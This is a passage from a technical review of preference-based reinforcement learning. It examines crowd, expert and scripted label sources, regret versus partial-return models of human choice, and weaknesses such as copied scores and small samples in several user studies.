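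The workers got written rules for every task and five example pairs that the authors had labelled and explained. The rules for Hopper and Walker closely resemble those that Kim and colleagues wrote for themselves, which put steady movement before distance. Yuan and colleagues also had experts label a small validation set, and discarded the labels of workers who matched too few of the experts' answers. During labelling, they looked for common mistakes and revised the instructions. They don't report the cut-off, how many labels they discarded or how often the workers agreed with one another.

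Uni-RLHF lists labels for 21 of the 24 recordings. The other three are the Adroit recordings of expert behaviour, which the workers' instructions don't mention either, but the results include crowd-label scores for all three. The agents behind those scores may have used reward models trained on other recordings of the same task, but the paper doesn't say so.

### What 98% agreement means

Yuan and colleagues tested their procedure on a simulated driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips each in three conditions: with the rules alone, with the examples added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition, reaching 98%.

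This number measures the workers' agreement with the experts. It is easy to misread because the paper calls the expert labels "oracle" and also uses that word for agents trained on the task reward. The paper gives no such figure for any of the D4RL tasks. The driving rules are also unusually easy to apply, whereas judging whether a hopper has "an unstable center of gravity" is more a matter of opinion. In the driving task, a car that arrives beats one that doesn't, a car that crashes or leaves the road loses, and otherwise the faster car wins.

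The filter also raises agreement partly by removing the workers who match the experts least often. Suppose five workers match the experts on 99%, 97%, 90%, 80% and 70% of pairs, an average of 87%. A 95% cut-off leaves two workers and raises the average to 98% without improving anyone's labels.

The filter also changes whose preferences the labels represent. A worker may sincerely prefer a fast, lurching walk to a slow, tidy one, but the filter treats that answer as a mistake. Yuan and colleagues write that the process "aligns the intent of crowdsourcing with experts", which is reasonable for a laboratory that wants its own criteria applied to thousands of pairs at low cost. The labels are then evidence that untrained people can apply an expert's criteria, but they are little evidence of what those people would have chosen by their own. Metcalf and colleagues also gave their crowd written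 rules, but settled disagreements by a majority vote of the raters.

### The better label source depends on the rest of the method

Yuan and colleagues paired a per-step reward model and a version of Preference Transformer with each of three algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC. TD3BC penalises the agent for actions that differ from the recorded ones. The scores are averages on D4RL's scale, from only three runs per dataset.

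| Tasks | Algorithm | Per-step, scripted | Per-step, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 73.7 | 73.29 | 69.9 | 69.09 | 81.63 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 50.9 | 50.14 | 52.09 | 55.65 | 78.28 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.86 | 63.33 | 71.76 | 76.45 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 58.91 | 55.94 | 57.67 | 56.12 | 57.17 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 29.3 | 37.06 | 45.55 | 50.14 | 50.71 |
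| AntMaze | TD3BC | 28.38 | 23.75 | 21.62 | 25.43 | 19.33 |
| Adroit | IQL | 53.46 | 49.33 | 55.39 | 54.08 | 59.43 |
| Adroit | CQL | 42.39 | 40.2 | 41.57 | 42.22 | 2.1 |
| Adroit | TD3BC | 2.64 | 1.83 | 5.4 | 5.62 | 14.22 |

On locomotion with IQL, the label source made almost no difference. With TD3BC, switching from scripted to crowd labels lowered the per-step model's score by 22.9 points but raised the transformer's by 8.4. A lab that tested only one of these combinations could have concluded that crowd labels are much worse, somewhat better or about as good. Researchers who claim that one source is better therefore need to specify the reward model and the algorithm.

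In the table, scripted labels lead in all six comparisons that use IQL, by at most 4.1 points. Nearly all of the 4.1-point gap comes from one Adroit recording, where the crowd-label agents' scores suggest that one of three runs failed. Crowd labels lead in all six comparisons that combine the transformer with CQL or TD3BC, but two of these leads are under one point.

Adroit adds little to the comparison because no agent scored above 11 with any labels on the four datasets for door and hammer that lack expert behaviour. On three driving tasks outside D4RL, IQL's average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with a task reward made of eight hand-tuned terms.

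A lack of information in the crowd labels doesn't seem to explain the large TD3BC gap. On Walker's medium recording, a per-step reward model fitted to crowd labels scored 78.4 with IQL and 26.3 with TD3BC, while one fitted to scripted labels scored 73.7 and 86.0. The crowd labels were evidently good enough to teach walking, but TD3BC did badly with the reward model fitted to them.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (*DPR*, 2025) provide further evidence that the labels weren't at fault. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to distinguish steps in preferred clips from steps in rejected ones, and used its output as the reward for each step. With the same crowd labels, TD3BC averaged 79.5 and 81.1 on locomotion using two versions of this reward, compared with 76.45 using the task reward. So TD3BC can learn well from crowd labels, even when the reward for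 a step doesn't depend on earlier steps.

Overestimated reward may be one reason the algorithms react so differently. According to *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward model that rates some steps too highly can lead an agent to join parts of different recorded episodes into a path that looks better than it is. TD3BC, unlike IQL, estimates the value of actions that are absent from the recorded data, so this error might harm TD3BC more. Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

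### Are scripted labels shortsighted?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that crowd labels sometimes work better because scripted ones are "prone to shortsighted behaviors" and lack a person's "global view". This is somewhat plausible, since a script that adds up reward over a clip ignores what will happen afterwards, whereas a viewer may notice that the robot is about to fall. But the script and the viewer judge the same 200 time steps, and the paper's results support the explanation only inconsistently.

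The problem should be clearest in AntMaze, because a script that sums the task reward can distinguish two clips only if the ant reaches the goal in one of them. With IQL, scripted labels still gave slightly higher scores than crowd labels under both reward models, and under the per-step model they also gave slightly higher scores than the task reward itself.

The CQL results fit the shortsightedness explanation better, with crowd labels ahead by 7.8 and 4.6 points on AntMaze. But the 7.8-point lead, for the per-step model, averages large differences in both directions. On one large-maze recording, crowd labels scored 44.5 and scripted labels 1.7, while on the other, crowd labels scored 0 and scripted labels 20.9. Shortsightedness might explain the first result, but then the second is hard to account for.

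With scripted labels, TD3BC with the per-step model scored 74.8 on locomotion, close to its score with the task reward. This suggests that the scripted labels themselves were not defective, since defective labels should lower scores across algorithms.

A narrower version of the idea may still be right. If people's choices depend on how a clip unfolds, only a reward model with access to history can represent that. This would be consistent with crowd labels leading scripted labels when the reward model is a transformer. However, crowd labels show no such advantage with IQL on any group of tasks. With CQL, their lead on locomotion using the transformer depends on Hopper's medium-replay recording, where crowd labels scored 53.0 and scripted labels 2.1. Without that recording, scripted labels lead by 58.3 to 56.0.

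### When the task reward scores worst

In these results, agents trained on labels often outscored agents trained on the task reward, even though the final score uses the task reward. On the expert pen recording, CQL scored −1.41 with the task reward, 138.34 with scripted labels and 121.14 with crowd labels, both with the per-step model. On the expert door and hammer recordings, it scored near 0 with the task reward and above 100 with either kind of label. These three recordings account for the gap in CQL's Adroit average, which is 2.1 with the task reward and about 42 with labels.

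A failure of CQL in the task-reward runs probably explains this result. Extra information in the scripted labels can't explain it, just as it couldn't with the 2017 oracle. Nearly all the task-reward scores match, to two decimal places, those published by Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) in *CORL*, the code library that Yuan and colleagues used for their agents. Yuan and colleagues seem to have copied these scores instead of running the agents again. Tarasov and colleagues found CQL "extremely sensitive" to its settings and had to tune it separately for each group of tasks. If the label-trained agents used different settings, the comparison measures the effect of those settings as well as the effect of the reward.

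TD3BC has the opposite result on the same pen recording. It scored 122.53 with the task reward but only 14.41 with scripted labels and 11.45 with crowd labels, again using the per-step model. Neither pair of results is strong evidence about the value of labels, but both weaken the paper's claim that human feedback is competitive with hand-designed rewards, at least where that claim depends on these columns. The IQL results are more believable because both kinds of agent work on most of the tasks.

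Some scores were also copied incorrectly. For the three Walker recordings, the table gives TD3BC the same task-reward scores as IQL (80.91, 82.15 and 111.72). The appendix repeats them with identical spreads of 3.17, 3.03 and 0.86, which two different algorithms would be unlikely to produce by chance. Tarasov and colleagues report 82.71, 85.62 and 110.03 for TD3BC. The three cells are probably wrong and the printed locomotion average of 76.45 right, because Tarasov and colleagues' values give that average, while the cells printed by Yuan and colleagues give 76.05.

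At least two other results in the paper look like copies:

- For Hopper's medium-replay recording, IQL with the transformer and scripted labels has a score of 64.42 and a spread of 21.52. TD3BC's task-reward result on that recording has exactly the same two numbers. Judging by the printed average, the correct score is about 59.
- A test of ways to choose pairs, with 100 labels for each method, gives AntMaze scores of 46.95 for random choice and 62.69 for choosing the most uncertain pairs. Both scores, and their spreads, also appear in the main results for agents trained with crowd labels, one for CQL and the other for IQL.

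The second case matters more because it leaves only the Hopper half of that test usable as evidence. On Hopper, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed scored 63.3, compared with 42.8 for choosing pairs at random.

### The same labels in later papers

A paper that cites this dataset may not have used human labels. The official code, *Clean-Offline-RLHF* (2024), stores crowd and scripted labels in separate folders and has one setting to switch between them. Pang and colleagues use both, with crowd labels for their main results. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the crowd labels for six locomotion and two AntMaze recordings, and takes its Meta-World labels from another project.

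Other recent papers, such as *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, still use the smaller collection by Kim and colleagues. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes only the pairs from that collection for most of its locomotion tests and labels them with a script. It uses human labels for Hopper's medium-replay recording, so its locomotion results mix scripted and human labels.

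That Hopper recording shows how much results can change even when the labels don't. Four papers have trained IQL agents on it with human labels:

| Paper | Labels | Per-step | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 500 from experts | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| *Uni-RLHF* | 2,000 from the crowd | 87.1 | 22.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | The same crowd labels | 91.7 | 88.8 |
| *PrefMoE* | The same crowd labels | 27.5 | 78.6 |

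The transformer in the last row has a newer design that processes observations and actions separately. The per-step models are more alike, yet their scores on the same crowd labels range from 27.5 to 91.7. The third row suggests that implementation differences explain the pattern in the first two rows, where expert labels seem to need a transformer and crowd labels a per-step model.

The change of sign with TD3BC is uncertain for the same reason. When Pang and colleagues reran the baselines with five seeds, IQL with the per-step model barely changed, at 72.7 on locomotion, but TD3BC with the transformer fell from 71.76 to 51.77. That 20-point drop is more than twice the 8.4-point lead crowd labels had over scripted ones. If the lower figure is right, crowd labels may have no advantage with the transformer either, although a fair test would need new runs with scripted labels too. The original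 results are still a good reason not to generalise from one combination, but they can't establish which label source is better for each combination.

These tasks also need surprisingly few labels. Pang and colleagues retrained their two reward models on random subsets of the crowd labels, with IQL as the learning algorithm. The models averaged 78.8 and 79.3 on locomotion with all 2,000 pairs, 76.9 and 81.3 with 50 pairs, and about 65 with two. Pang and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels may make larger sets less useful. But two comparisons can hardly convey what a crowd wants from a walking robot, so it seems at least as likely that much of the performance comes from the recordings, as Shin et al. found for other offline tasks.

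*PrefMoE* treats the same labels as a mixture of conflicting preferences. Its reward model has four parts that can specialise in different criteria, and another network sets each part's weight for a given clip. In one experiment, the training labels came from 10, 25, 50 or 100 workers. The ordinary transformer got worse as the number of workers grew, while the four-part model hardly changed. This suggests that the filter left real differences between workers, but the paper doesn't directly measure how often they disagreed.

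The size of the improvement is also doubtful. Across the six locomotion datasets, the four-part model averaged about 84 and the per-step baseline averaged 60.7, but the per-step model in *Uni-RLHF* had already averaged 81.2 on the same datasets with the same labels and IQL.

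## People who were taught the reward function before labelling

When human and synthetic labels disagree, the raters may want something that the task reward leaves out. Two studies of a driving game largely ruled out this explanation by teaching people the reward function before they labelled. Their raters still often disagreed with a program that adds up the reward in each clip.

### A delivery game with known prices

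Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a 10-by-10 grid on which a delivery van moves one cell at a time. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Any other move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1 more.

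The instructions presented these points as dollars, and participants drove the van on practice maps. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people and kept 50, who supplied 1,812 preferences. They excluded 58 people for low scores on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 for preferring a segment that included hitting a sheep to one that did not. The second exclusion removes people for contradicting the reward function on the most obvious pairs, so it should make the remaining labels agree more with the reward function.

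A grid world is much simpler than a walking robot. A computer can work out the best route from every cell, and a person can see roughly how far the van is from its destination. It is harder to see whether a robot's lurching step will end in a fall or a run. The results therefore show how people judge behaviour when the goal and the likely future are both fairly clear.

### Partial return and regret

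The standard oracle compares segments by their partial return, which is the reward summed over the segment. For a segment $\sigma$ with $H$ steps and reward $r_t$ at step $t$,

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t.$$

Knox and colleagues proposed regret as an alternative. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that the agent can still collect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from then on. If a segment starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_H$, and chance plays no part in the task, its regret is

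$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[S(\sigma) + V^*(s_H)\big].$$

This is the amount by which the segment lowers the best total the agent could have achieved. It is zero if every move was optimal and positive otherwise. Both preference models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but one applies it to partial return and the other to regret:

$$P_{\text{partial}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}, \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}.$$

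Suppose the van is eight moves from its destination on ordinary road. Its best route is seven moves with a reward of $-1$ each and a final move with a reward of 50, so $V^*(s_0) = 43$. In segment A, it drives three cells towards the destination. In segment B, it drives three cells the other way and finds a coin in the third.

| | A: towards the destination | B: away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
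| Moves left at the end | 5 | 11 |
| Best reward still available | 46 | 40 |
| Regret | 43 − (−3 + 46) = 0 | 43 − (−2 + 40) = 5 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret | 99% | 1% |

An oracle that sums reward always picks B, but most people who want the van to deliver its parcel would presumably pick A, even if they know exactly what a coin is worth. The same conflict arises in Kim and colleagues' AntMaze example, where one ant is nearer the goal but walking away from it.

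### Regret predicted people's choices better

Knox and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the 1,812 human preferences, using cross-entropy loss on labels held out from fitting. A lower loss is better, and a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

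Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Losses of 0.620 and 0.573 correspond to giving the rater's actual answer a typical probability of about 54% and 56%. These figures somewhat understate how well both models predict, because neither can predict a "same" answer, and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.693. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but the gap may be a different size on ordinary pairs.

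The model in the last row of the table has a separate weight for each of the three parts of regret. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the final state and −0.53 for the value of the starting state. These would be 1 and −1 under pure regret, and both 0 under pure partial return. People apparently cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the reward it collected on the way, but adjusted for where it started only about half as much as pure regret requires.

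Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but fitted the rate to the data instead of assuming 10%. This change didn't improve any of the three models. The result may partly reflect the exclusion of careless raters, but it suggests random slips weren't the main reason for the poor predictions.

The choice of model affected the agents' driving less than it affected the predictions. With about 180 or more human preferences, reward functions learned under either model led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

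### Training raters and rewording the question

If people don't judge segments the way an algorithm assumes, a researcher can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in the same delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered towards partial return, or a group steered towards regret. Everyone first learned the reward function.

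The experiments used three kinds of intervention:

- **Display.** The screen showed each segment's partial return or regret during labelling, without telling raters to use it. This is impossible in a real application, where nobody knows the reward function.
- **Training.** Raters learned to calculate the partial return ("score so far") or the best total still possible ("biggest possible final score"), and practised choosing by it with feedback. A follow-up experiment trained people on the delivery game but had them label a space game with different rewards.
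- **Question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret).

The table gives the share of human labels that matched a program that always follows the target rule.

| Intervention | Raters per group | Target rule | Control group | Steered group |
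|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | 42 to 43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

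The control groups are the most useful part of this table for judging synthetic labels. These people knew the reward function, but only 49% to 60% of their labels matched those of an oracle that sums reward. In all four experiments, more of their labels matched those based on regret. This was true even in the training experiment, where the control group had learned about the "score so far" and not about regret.

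Ties probably account for some of the mismatch. Many moves earn the same reward, so two three-move segments will often have equal partial returns, and a person who prefers one of them disagrees with the oracle. Exact ties would be rare on a robot task whose reward changes continuously, so the 49% to 60% range shouldn't be applied to the Walker or the Hopper.

Steering people towards partial return worked much better than steering them towards regret, probably because they already leaned towards regret. Teaching regret had no effect on labels in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and people taught regret did report more difficulty concentrating than those taught partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale).

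Rewording the question takes almost no effort, and it raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points. Another experiment added tunnels that move the van to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. In that experiment, asking about "better decision-making" lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the change was not statistically significant.

The evidence for the smaller effects is weak. Most groups had only nine or ten people, but the significance tests treat each group's roughly 450 to 500 labels as independent. Some reported p-values also don't fit the percentages. For example, a rise from 60.0% to 86.3% should give a p-value far below the reported 0.049. The large shifts from display and training are more convincing because they exceed 20 points for partial return in three separate experiments.

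### Do the interventions change what the labels measure?

Someone who has learned to pick the path with the higher "score so far" may no longer be reporting a preference. This is almost literally true in the training experiment, where the steered groups had to say which path had the higher score, while the control group said which path they preferred. The measured effect of training therefore includes the effect of changing the question.

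Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how raters use their underlying reward function to make a choice, not the function itself. A football fan can say which team scored more in the last ten minutes, or which team played better, without changing which team they support. Both answers are informative if the listener knows which question the fan was answering. Likewise, an algorithm that assumes raters choose by partial return should learn more from raters who do.

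This is a reasonable defence in the delivery game, where everyone worked from the same reward function. But the experimenters supplied that function, so the study can't show what would happen to preferences people already have. Raters trained on partial return also didn't fully accept the rule. When asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. If people judging a robot's gait got the same training, they might ignore an approaching fall that they care about, and researchers would have no known reward function to help them detect the loss.

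Another concern is that the training simply taught people the game better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that better understanding should make a group's labels fit both models better, but each trained group's labels fitted its target model best. This answer is persuasive for partial return, because the group trained towards it gave labels that fitted regret worse than the control group's labels did.

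The answer is less certain for regret, because the regret-trained labels fitted partial return at least as well as the control labels did, as we would expect if the training had improved understanding. Only 1 of 11 people in the regret group failed the comprehension and attention checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups.

### What an oracle that sums reward leaves out

Standard synthetic labels follow partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip, so they can differ from human labels even if the rater and the benchmark have the same goal. A Walker that topples at the end of a clip may have earned more reward during it than one that has just got to its feet, but a person who wants it to walk has good reason to prefer the second. B-Pref's Myopic teacher doesn't fix this, because it also counts only rewards within the clip.

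Low label agreement is therefore poor evidence that raters made mistakes or wanted something else. It doesn't necessarily predict worse agents either. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that fitting a partial-return model to regret-based preferences can produce a well-shaped reward. In the delivery game, that model learned good rewards from the labels of regret-trained raters but often failed with those of raters trained on partial return, the rule it assumes.

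The failures occur because, under partial return, labels on segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the reward. A reward of −1 per move and a reward of +1 per move fit the labels equally well, but with +1 the van earns most by never arriving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results after adding 50 synthetic labels for pairs in which one van reached its destination early. The problem doesn't arise in DMControl, where episodes have a fixed length, so this result is little evidence about synthetic labels there.

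Some recent benchmarks base their labels on a trained agent instead of partial return. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) first trains an agent on the task reward, then uses that agent's value estimates to calculate the regret of each segment. Accurate estimates were hard to obtain, and the paper found this method better than several others, including one based on the agent's action probabilities. *PAWS* (2026) nevertheless takes its labels from action probabilities, on the grounds that they reflect the relative quality of actions. In both cases the labels still come from the task reward and depend on how good the trained agent is.

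*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing whole episodes. No reward can be gained or lost after an episode ends, so partial return and regret rank two episodes the same way if both start in the same state and the environment is deterministic. However, comparing whole episodes gives the reward model less information about which moments mattered. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that partial-return labels don't match human judgements, but the evidence it cites is the 2022 study of the delivery game.

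Regret may not be the right model for robots, because it assumes that a rater can recognise the best possible behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people instead judge a segment by its reward plus the reward they expect to follow, and that expectation could be wrong. The two models probably give similar results for a delivery van but could differ widely for a stumbling Walker. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave experiments with robots to future work.

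## Small user studies added to synthetic benchmarks

Metcalf, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and their colleagues set out to study raters, but most papers in this field introduce an algorithm. In many of them, the researchers develop the method and compare it with its rivals using synthetic labels, then add a short study in which a few people do the labelling.

### About half of the papers test on outsiders

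In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024 and reported that fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the papers' own authors. They found the papers by searching Google for three phrases and looking through work that cites Christiano and colleagues or PEBBLE. They excluded unpublished preprints, purely theoretical papers and anything about language models.

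Their list has 22 papers with outside participants and 23 without, but a 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears in both groups, once with 40 participants and once with none. If it is counted only as a paper with participants, the split is 22 to 22. The list also omits *Preference Transformer*, whose authors did their own labelling, and *Uni-RLHF*, which paid crowd workers. It is therefore safer to say that about half of the papers used outside participants than that fewer than half did.

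Studies with outside participants were usually small. Of the 22 papers, 18 give the number of participants, with a median of 19. Only 41% of the 22 included non-experts. A "yes" in the list also doesn't show how much of a paper's evidence came from people, since a study with four participants counts the same as one with 143.

### Four recent studies

Muslimani and Taylor ran their own user study for SDP, a method that starts training the reward model before anyone answers a query. An agent acts at random for 50,000 steps, a program labels every step with the lowest possible reward, and the reward model learns from these labels.

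Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested R4, which learns from ratings instead of comparisons. In *Residual Reward Models* (RRM), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) use preferences to learn a correction to a rough reward function written in advance. VOTP, the method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, needs only about ten labelled pairs. It uses a video-recognition network to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs and copies the preferences to them.

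| Method | People | Human labels | Tasks | Training runs | Rival with human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 16 | 40 or 48 comparisons per run | Pendulum, cart-pole | One per person and method | PEBBLE | Better final score or faster learning on both tasks |
| R4 | 8 | 100 ratings per person and task | Reacher, Hopper | Five per person and method | RbRL, an older rating method | Final return −27.7 against −44.6 (Reacher), 1,410 against 724 (Hopper) |
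| RRM | 5 | 400 comparisons per run | Opening a window | Five per method | PEBBLE | Faster learning and a higher success rate |
| VOTP | 4, plus labels reused from Kim and colleagues | Number not stated; 10 comparisons per dataset with scripted labels | Seven offline datasets | Five per dataset | None in simulation | Average score 75.5, against 78.6 with scripted labels |

### Easy tasks and helpful instructions

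Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that an agent can learn from few labels, so that volunteers' sessions would last no more than an hour and a half. In both tasks, the agent has to swing a pole up and balance it. The pendulum turned out to be very simple, so they added the cart-pole partway through. People therefore tested SDP only on tasks that need few labels, whereas one Meta-World task in the synthetic experiments used 7,500.

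The instructions also told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher, even if neither agent is doing well. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the pendulum task gives reward only when the pole is almost upright, so a teacher that adds up this reward can't separate two clips in which the pole hangs at different heights, but a participant who follows the instructions can. As with the upright Ant in 2017, some of the human labels' success may be due to the rule participants were given. The comparison between SDP and PEBBLE is still fair, because the same people labelled for both methods under the same rule. However, the paper doesn't report which method each person labelled for first, and practice could have favoured the later one.

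Three of the four papers have at least one task in their human study that they did not include in their synthetic experiments (the pendulum, Hopper and the window). Without results from scripted labels on those tasks, we can't tell whether the agent performs worse with human labels.

Human and scripted labels can be compared on the cart-pole. With SDP and human labels, final returns averaged 614 for participants with a computing background and 649 for the others, compared with 534 for scripted labels in the main experiments. Muslimani and Taylor take the similar performance to suggest that their synthetic results can carry over to people. But the agents given human labels had networks with 1,024 units per layer and trained for 300,000 steps, while the settings for the main experiments were 256 units and 500,000 steps, so the difference in scores may come from the networks.

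They also report that SDP worked equally well across age, gender, education and expertise, because they found no statistically significant differences. On the pendulum, participants with a computing background trained agents to an average return of 642, compared with 328 for those without. This roughly twofold difference was not significant, but only seven people did the task, so the study was too small to show that non-experts do as well as experts.

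### Volunteers who could see the return

In Cao and colleagues' study, five volunteers watched two animated clips side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose one. Above each clip, the screen showed the task reward the robot had earned in it. The volunteers were supposed to avoid ties so that every query would produce a preference, and the number was meant to help them choose when they couldn't tell which clip was better.

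Showing raters a number from the task reward function contaminates their labels, because the agent is supposed to learn that function without seeing it. A rater who relies on the number gives the same answer as an oracle. Suppose raters are unsure about 30% of pairs and agree with the task reward on 75% of the rest. If they guess when unsure, their overall agreement with the task reward is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5%. If they use the number when unsure, it rises to 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 100% = 82.5%, although their judgement is no better.

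Cao and colleagues answer that displaying the return did not make the volunteers act as oracles. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower return, because a clip with a high return can still look clumsy or indirect. This is good evidence that people sometimes go against the displayed return when they have a clear opinion. It doesn't show how they labeled close pairs, where the return was meant to help, and the paper doesn't report how often the labels agreed with the return.

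In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game, displaying each segment's summed reward raised agreement with that sum by about 27 points, which suggests that the influence can be large. Robot clips may be easier to judge by eye, so the effect on Cao and colleagues' volunteers could have been smaller.

A small increase in wrong labels can sharply reduce RRM's success rate. In a synthetic test on Meta-World's button-pressing task, RRM with a hand-written starting reward succeeded 98.8% of the time when 10% of labels were wrong, but only 46.0% when 15% were. If the display kept the volunteers' error rate below a similar threshold, training with the same volunteers might have failed without it. Since PEBBLE was trained under the same protocol, the study still supports the claim that RRM needs fewer labels than PEBBLE, but it is weaker evidence that RRM works with unaided human judgement. Cao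 and colleagues could have avoided this problem by letting the volunteers answer "equal", which seems to have helped the reward model in both B-Pref and the crowd study.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

A reward model can learn from a comparison which of two clips is better, but not by how much or whether either is any good. If the robots in both clips fall over immediately, the rater can only say that the clips are equal. With ratings, the rater judges each clip separately on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and so can mark both as bad.

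R4 uses ratings by turning them into a ranking. It takes one clip from each rating class, adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, ranks the clips by these sums and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose a person gave three clips ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = 0.67.$$

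The loss is zero when the two orders match. In practice, R4 uses smoothed ranks, because an optimiser can't improve a reward model through whole-number ranks. The older method, RbRL, assigns each class a fixed band of returns and pulls every clip in the class towards the middle of its band, whereas R4 lets clips in the same class have different returns.

Being free to choose their own scales may suit human raters. The eight participants used anywhere from 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. The participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar task returns, which a simulated rater would not do, since it sorts clips by return. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the task reward leaves out.

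The instructions support this reading to some extent. For Reacher, they ranked staying near the target above touching it several times, and slow, controlled movement above fast movement. Two clips with the same total reward could easily differ in these respects. But people also change their standards over an hour of rating, and participants were allowed to extend their scales as they went. Showing some clips twice would have helped separate a real preference from drift, but the paper reports no such check. The final scores can't distinguish the two either, because they come from the task reward.

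R4 clearly beat RbRL on both tasks, and on Reacher its agents did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. The printed averages, spreads and test values for Hopper fit the six people who took part, but those for Reacher fit only five people, although seven took part. R4's lead on Reacher is large enough that two more people would probably not overturn it.

Participants reported a low workload for rating, 2.05 on a seven-point scale. No group made comparisons on the same tasks, so the study doesn't show whether rating was easier than comparing.

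### An average that hides one large drop

VOTP's scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels suggest that the label source hardly matters. The table behind them has some minor errors. The text mentions six datasets, but the table lists seven and averages over all of them. Two Meta-World tasks, sliding a plate and sweeping a puck into a hole, have the same scripted score, 57.6 with a spread of 5.4. The main results also give 57.6 for both tasks, but with a spread of 7.4 for sweeping. The shared average may be a coincidence, since each score comes from 125 test episodes and can only change in steps of 0.8. The repeated spread looks like a copying error, but neither it nor the mismatch in the number of datasets affects the averages.

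Nearly all of the gap comes from one dataset, Walker's medium-expert recording, where human labels lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8. Without that dataset, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9.

That score of 90.8, from an agent trained with human labels, is lower than what an agent achieved with no reward information. In another experiment in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained on the same recording with every reward set to zero scored 100.7 just by imitating the recorded behaviour. VOTP's copying of labels may have contributed to the lower score. If ten labels determine the preferences for 10,000 other pairs, a single choice that conflicts with the task reward can spread to many of them.

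The other six datasets are a better test of VOTP. On each, the agent trained on human labels beat the zero-reward agent by between 9 and 56 points, so it clearly learned something from the labels. However, the Hopper and Walker labels came from Kim and colleagues, who are experts. Only the four people who labelled the Meta-World tasks were from outside robotics.

This comparison omits one recording, Hopper's medium-replay, because the main experiments already use human labels for it. According to a footnote, scripted labels had remained ineffective there for every method, even in large numbers. Choosing the label source that works makes sense for training a hopper, but in a benchmark it hides a case where the two sources gave very different results.

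### One rival is not enough to test a ranking

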